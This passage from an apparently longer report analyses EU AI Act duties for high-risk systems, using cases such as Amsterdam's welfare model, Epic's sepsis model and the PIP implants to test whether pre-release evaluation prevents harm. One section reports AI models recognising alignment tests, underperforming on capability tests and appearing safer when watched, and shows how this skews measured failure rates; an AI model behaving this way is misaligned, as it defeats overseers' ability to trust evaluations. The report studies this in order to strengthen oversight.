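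#### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

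The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority, and the AI Office passes the information on to that authority.

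The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that reports should help to detect risks early and allow quick action. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, says the draft explains what makes an incident serious and how the duty to report serious incidents fits with reporting under other EU laws. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, so for recruitment software it starts on 2 December 2027.

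For the ranking company, the relevant incidents are breaches of fundamental rights law, such as unlawful discrimination. Unlike physical harm or damage to property, such a breach doesn't have to be "serious", so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection is enough. But discrimination by software is rarely visible in a single rejection. If the software finds a smaller share of suitable women than of suitable men, the 15 days for reporting don't start until the company or the employer notices the gap. Incident reports in hiring will therefore depend heavily on how well companies monitor their software.

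#### Corrective action

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, even if nobody has been harmed. It must also tell the deployers and any distributors or importers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. The ranking company can recall online software by switching it off. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority, and the notified body if there is one.

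The rules on changes can delay urgent corrections. If the ranking company retrains its software to remove a bias, the new version may need a new assessment, which the company can do itself within days if it has kept its tests ready. A provider that depends on a notified body may have to switch its system off while it waits for the assessment.

### The exemption for older systems

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems released before the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For recruitment software, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. The bans on prohibited practices still apply to older systems, as do other laws, such as the GDPR and equality law.

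The exemption also covers later sales. According to recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that lawfully released one unit before the cut-off may keep selling units of "the same type and model" as long as the design remains unchanged. If the ranking company sells its software to one supermarket in November 2027, it can sell the same version to 500 other private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, a technical file or a CE mark. Those employers are exempt too, so they will not have to tell applicants about the software under Article 26.

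Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. If the ranking company sells one product to both public hospitals and supermarkets, that product must comply by then. The company could try to avoid this deadline for its private customers by splitting the product into separate public and private versions.

The Act does not define "type and model". Before the amendment, Ferrario observed that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. Ferrario's example was two airport face recognition systems with the same underlying models but different interfaces and speeds. Under the amended exemption, the answer to such a question can determine whether the Act applies at all.

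### "Significant change" and "substantial modification"

The Act does not define a significant change in design either. Recital 177 of the 2024 text says that it should mean the same in substance as a substantial modification, but the two concepts do not match exactly:

| | Significant change in design | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Older systems that the Act exempts | Systems that have had a conformity assessment |
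| Compared with | The design at the cut-off date | The system as the provider assessed it |
| Planned changes | No exception | Do not count |
| New purpose, same design | Not in Article 111(2), but mentioned in recital 177 | Counts |
| Result | The provider must comply with the Act for the first time | The provider must repeat the assessment |

An older system had no first assessment, so its provider cannot rely on having planned a change in one. Replacing the language model could therefore end the exemption for an older version of the ranking software, even though a newer version would need no new assessment if its provider had adequately planned for the change in its first assessment.

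Medical device law has a similar exemption, which lets manufacturers continue selling certain older devices if they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. Official guidance sorts software updates into significant and non-significant changes. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for defining substantial modification, but it fits the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market even better because it interprets almost the same words.

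### The incentive to release early and change nothing

The exemption gives companies an incentive to release a product shortly before the cut-off and then leave it unchanged. A company that first sells its ranking software on 30 November 2027 avoids costs faced by a competitor that releases on or after 2 December. The 2026 amendment moved the cut-off, which gave companies sixteen more months to release recruitment software under the exemption.

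The worst effect may be to discourage repairs. A company that discovers its exempt software underrates women may fear that correcting it would count as a significant change and make the product subject to the whole Act. Leaving the bias in place would be cheaper, unless someone sues under equality law.

The lawmakers wanted the exemption to give providers enough time, clarify the rules for systems already on the market and avoid disrupting their use. Without the rule on type and model, a company that lawfully supplied its software to one employer in November would need a full assessment to supply an identical copy to another in December. Forcing every older system to comply on the same day would also have put more pressure on the few notified bodies.

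These are good reasons for a transition period, but they do not explain why it never ends for private users. The exemption for older medical devices has end dates, and the AI Act gives public authorities until 2030. A job applicant needs the same protection from biased software whether the employer is a supermarket or a public hospital. Extending the 2030 deadline to private users would have given companies more than two and a half years after the cut-off to adapt their recruitment software.

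Many companies will find it difficult to freeze the design. The ranking company depends on a supplier that may retire the old language model, and replacing it could end the exemption. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it unchanged for years, but its product will fall behind competitors', and some employers will ask for a CE mark.

A company that relies on the exemption should be able to prove when it first sold the product and that the design has not changed since. It could keep the first sales contract and a digital fingerprint of the version it sold, which is a code that changes if anyone alters the files. deVadoss proposes such fingerprints for certified systems, but they would be just as useful to an authority checking an exempt system. If the language model runs on a supplier's computers, the company will also need the supplier to confirm that the model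 has not changed.

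## Whether evaluation before release prevents harm

No provider has yet taken a high-risk AI system through the AI Act's mandatory process, so nobody can measure how much harm the process prevents. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from AI systems tested under other rules or none, and from a medical scandal in which a notified body certified a dangerous product.

The argument that the Act will prevent harm has five premises:

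1. Systems that cause serious harm fall in the high-risk class.
2. Tests before release can reveal the harm.
3. Whoever assesses the system will find the fault and admit it.
4. The provider then fixes the system or does not release it.
5. Authorities catch providers that evade the rules, and evasion costs more than compliance.

Small weaknesses in the five premises compound. If each premise held for 80% of harmful systems, independently of the others, the process would stop 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of them. That could still make it worthwhile, but about two thirds of harmful systems would be released.

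### Do harmful systems fall in the high-risk class?

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a magazine article, describes the best-known European case of harm from an algorithm, which the Dutch state used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, so a new system of this kind would be high-risk.

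Other cases in the same article fit the Act less clearly. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, but its software worked largely by fixed rules, so it might not count as an AI system under the Act. In Japan, an AI system wrongly flagged families for child abuse investigations. Annex III does not name child protection, so a similar system in Europe would be hard to classify.

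Lawmakers wrote the list with known scandals in mind, so it probably fits past harms better than future ones. A companionship chatbot, for example, doesn't clearly fall under any of the eight areas, whatever harm it does. The Act also excludes military and national security systems and many older products, and some providers will misjudge doubtful cases. The first premise is therefore fairly reliable for hiring, credit and welfare, but much less reliable for new kinds of product.

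### What Amsterdam's tests revealed

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most governments test theirs. Lighthouse Reports' investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, examines the model's code, along with results the city calculated at the journalists' request.

Smart Check scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent applications with high scores to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

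The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
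| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated foreigners worse on the first three measures and Dutch citizens worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weight of cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate. The pilot's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register lists equal treatment among the advantages and cites the bias analysis.

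From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign applicants, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but those the model prompted were barely more likely to find an error than those caseworkers had started. The city shelved the model in November.

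The early tests exposed a bias that the city would otherwise have put into practice, but their results for the corrected version did not hold in the three-month pilot. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the model learned to flag too many people. A higher threshold could have solved that problem. Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation for the reversed bias, and chance may have played a part because the pilot was so short. The city shared only totals and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

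The decisive evidence came from a pilot that used the system on real applicants who needed money. Under the AI Act, a city that ran such a pilot outside a regulatory sandbox before the conformity assessment would need the applicants' informed consent, and people who depend on welfare may find it hard to refuse.

### When a maker's figures do not hold up elsewhere

Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

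In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

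When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose sharply to 0.80, within Epic's range. A warning is much less useful by then, because doctors may already have noticed the infection. A maker can therefore report a correct figure that gives little evidence of whether the product helps.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the threshold to their own patients. The study also covered only one hospital system and an early version of the model. Still, hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders published a large independent check. The AI Act would have required the maker to use test data suited to the place of use and to justify its choice of performance measures. Those duties address the right weakness, but they do not guarantee that anyone repeats the test at another hospital.

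### Models that suspect a test

Some recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports on tests of advanced models before release. In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by placing it in a staged situation where it could misbehave.

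A model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes some models that perform worse than they can on tests of dangerous abilities, and others that appear safer and more cooperative than they are.

deVadoss shows how this can distort a measured failure rate. Suppose a system fails in 10% of real cases. It recognises 90% of test cases as tests and fails in only 2% of those. The test will show a failure rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and the system will pass a limit of 5% that it really exceeds by a wide margin. Testing more cases would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure.

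This problem does not affect most ordinary high-risk systems. Smart Check adds up points for 15 characteristics and cannot detect that it is being tested. Neither can many credit-scoring models. The applicant-ranking software is more exposed because it uses a language model. But the model receives one CV and one job description, and a good test CV looks just like a real one. The 96% figure comes from staged scenarios, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would recognise a test CV.

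The model is more likely to recognise a test if the company builds an agent that searches files and sends emails, because a simulated office is harder to make convincing. It might also recognise a crude bias test, for example if the invented applicants have stereotypical names and implausibly neat careers. The company should therefore use realistic CVs and give the model exactly the same instructions as in normal use.

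deVadoss proposes a stronger check, in which the auditor secretly selects a random sample of real cases in advance and judges the results afterwards. The system cannot behave better on the sample, because nothing distinguishes it from the other cases. The method needs live cases, so a provider can use it before release only in a real-world trial. Otherwise it belongs in monitoring after release.

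### Will the assessor find the fault and admit it?

A provider that assesses its own software can pass by testing on easy cases. Suppose 80% of real CVs are tidy, and the ranking software misjudges 2% of tidy CVs and 22% of untidy ones. Its true error rate is 6%, but if only 5% of the test CVs are untidy, the measured rate is 3%. deVadoss suggests penalising a company when the mix of cases it declared differs from the mix it meets in practice. The penalty would limit this kind of manipulation but not eliminate it, because a company can still benefit from a small misstatement.

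It is also hard for a provider to admit a failure when nobody has defined what counts as one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court decisions that clarify what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but the researchers are unsure whether anyone is developing them. They warn that providers may only show that one model outperforms another, as is usual in machine learning. The ranking company could report that its new version outperforms the old one without establishing whether either is good enough to decide who gets an interview.

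#### The breast implants that passed

An outside assessor can miss a fault too, especially when the manufacturer hides it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, the assessors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. They never inspected the implants or the company's business records, which could have shown what silicone it was buying.

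French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. The Court held that EU law at the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but did require them to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires surprise audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but does not require surprise ones, so the makers of biometric systems may have advance notice of every audit. However, software is easier to check than a physical material such as silicone, because an assessor can record a digital fingerprint of the version it approved and compare it with the version that customers use.

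The PIP case shows that a certificate is only as reliable as the evidence the assessor examined. Because the case involved deliberate fraud, it is not evidence of how often notified bodies miss honest mistakes. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, there will be no outside assessor, so preventing harm through evaluation before release depends on companies being willing to find fault with their own products.

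### Is a faulty system fixed or withheld?

Amsterdam's case is encouraging because the city abandoned a project it had worked on since 2019, even though it had projected savings of €2.4 million a year. But the city was unusually willing to test. Its project manager wanted to "see if it was going to work", and it gave journalists the code when they asked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after outsiders had investigated it. France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

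The AI Act would make such tests compulsory for new systems like these, which is better than letting a city decide whether to run them. But a company might not respond to a bad result as Amsterdam did. The ranking company may have salaries to pay and no other product, and it can change its threshold or retrain the software and try again.

Repairing a model can also move the harm to someone else. When Amsterdam corrected its model's bias against foreigners, the model became less fair to full-time parents. A model often cannot be equal on every measure at once, but a bad one can still improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. After a repair, a provider should repeat all its tests, including those for groups it was not trying to help.

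Withholding a system does not remove all harm either, since people still have to make the decisions. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often than others, according to Pulitzer Center. The city knew this because it had tested its caseworkers the same way as the model, which few organisations do. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether dropping a system makes people better or worse off.

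Testing cannot resolve some objections to an AI system. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, persuaded the city to remove characteristics such as age from the model. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project. A conformity assessment would not settle this dispute, because it does not address whether anyone should use the system.

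### How authorities can catch evasion

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant to their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If an authority cannot get information about the language model inside the ranking software, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

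Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, authorities may also obtain products under a false identity and test them, a power that suits AI well. An official could pose as an employer, subscribe to the applicant-ranking software and submit a thousand invented applications. The company would not know which customer was the official, so it could not give that customer special treatment.

Article 79 sets out what happens when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

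1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter period.
3. If the company does not act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable action in their markets. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

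A company that has never tested its software properly could hardly do so and write a full technical file within the three-week deadline, so in practice it would have to stop selling the software.

However, authorities need a reason to investigate. Under Article 85 anyone can complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, and a rejected applicant rarely has evidence of what the software did. Employees know more, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer who saw a manager change a threshold may be the best source an authority can get.

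#### Systems that providers misclassify

A provider can avoid the whole process by claiming that its system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). Under *Article 80*, which the European Commission publishes online, an authority that disagrees sets the provider a deadline to comply. Providers face a fine if they miss the deadline or misclassified the system on purpose.

A company that makes an honest mistake therefore faces little more than having to comply late, and deliberate evasion is hard to prove. A company with a plausible memo could sell a product as an exempt "CV formatter" for years and start testing only when an authority objects. Its advertising might reveal the evasion, for instance if the company promises in a brochure to put the best candidates at the top.

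Under Article 80, authorities are to use the EU database, which lists exempt systems. But the procedure covers only providers that rely on the exemption. A company that claims its product falls outside Annex III entirely does not register it, so the authority has to find it another way.

#### The AI Office's new powers

For the systems that the AI Office supervises itself, the European Parliament and Council set out its powers in the new Articles 75a to 75d. Employers and other outside customers that use these systems remain under national supervision. The Office may:

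- order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it and preserve relevant data
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a court's permission where national law requires it
- close a case in return for binding commitments
- fine a company for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to it, including those that Article 99 does not list
- impose penalties for each day that a company refuses to cooperate or obey a decision.

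The daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is €50,000 a day. The AI Office must first present its preliminary findings and let the company see the file, except for confidential documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

If a national authority suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it refuses. This puts the largest companies under a supervisor that also knows their models, but it makes one body a bottleneck. The amendment provides for the Office to have "adequate resources", though the normal budget process will determine how much.

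### Are the authorities ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and many, including Germany, missed the deadline. The European Parliament and Council did not specify how many were late when they postponed the high-risk duties. Even a designated authority may have no staff who can test a language model. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing facilities that can advise authorities, which should help the smaller states.

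New York City's hiring law shows that a legal power can achieve little without active checks. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely decide the outcome, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool or is evading the law.

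*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how the city enforced the law. The responsible agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Although these were not proven breaches, the difference suggests that the agency missed most of what a more expert reviewer would have questioned.

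The EU law has some advantages over New York's. It places the main duties on the software's provider, so one inspection can protect applicants to hundreds of employers, and its database gives authorities a list of products to start from. New York's fines are also small, at no more than $1,500 per violation. But under both laws, companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Applicants also seldom notice the harm these laws address, so a European authority that waits for complaints will probably receive few.

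### Does evasion cost more than compliance?

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, which since the 2026 amendment include small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company that gives an authority or notified body misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. When setting a fine, authorities must consider, among other things, how many people were harmed, what the company gained and whether it reported the breach itself.

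The maximum fine for a corporation with a turnover of €1 billion is €30 million, which is a serious deterrent. If the ranking company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000. Each member state also decides whether and how much authorities can fine public bodies, so a city that skipped the tests might not be fined.

Estimates of what compliance costs vary widely, mostly because of their assumptions. The best-known ones date from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal:

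| Estimate | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's impact assessment | €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification | An average system that costs €170,000 to develop |
| Supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) | About €29,000 per system | The company does none of the required work already |
| Same study, quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, then about €71,000 a year | The company has no such system |
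| Centre for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 for a small business | The highest set-up cost plus the first year's upkeep |

The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, calculated that the cost it had estimated would take 40% of the profit of a business with €10 million in turnover. CEPS researchers objected that this was an extreme case, because many companies already test and document their products and some already have a quality management system. Their objection is sound, but a young company may well be close to the extreme case. None of these estimates includes the savings from the simplified quality system for small companies or the cost of following standards that did not yet exist.

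By the CEPS figures, a small company that starts from nothing could pay more to comply than the maximum fine for breaching its duties. Suppose the ranking company could save €60,000 by skipping its tests and paperwork. If the maximum fine is €120,000, complying costs less on average only when the chance of getting caught is above 50%. If the authority also orders the company to stop selling, and it loses another €1 million in profit, a chance of about 5% is enough. The power to remove a product from the market is therefore a much stronger deterrent for small providers than the fine, but it works only if authorities inspect enough companies to make even a 5% chance believable.

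#### The products that never appear

Critics also argue that compliance costs keep useful systems off the market. Most of these costs are fixed, so a bill of €60,000 comes to €60 per customer for a product with 1,000 customers but €3,000 for one with 20. Products for small markets, such as ranking software that works in Maltese, would disappear first, and the people who would have benefited would not know about them.

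deVadoss makes a related point about how authorities count harm. If they record only the failures of AI systems, withdrawing a system will always look like an improvement, even when the human alternative is so slow or expensive that people are worse off overall. A hospital that switches off a good sepsis alarm reports no more alarm failures, but some patients may get treatment later.

This argument depends on the missing products being useful, which the tests are supposed to establish. Hospitals thought the sepsis model was useful when they bought it. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, but a trial showed that it increased them. A company that cannot afford to measure how many suitable applicants its software rejects has little basis for claiming that the software helps employers or applicants.

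The criticism is more convincing when applied to work that reveals nothing about the product, such as describing the same procedure in several documents. In the CEPS study, setting up a quality management system costs at least six times as much as making one product meet the requirements. Lawmakers who want to save small companies money without weakening protection should therefore keep the tests and cut the administrative work around them.
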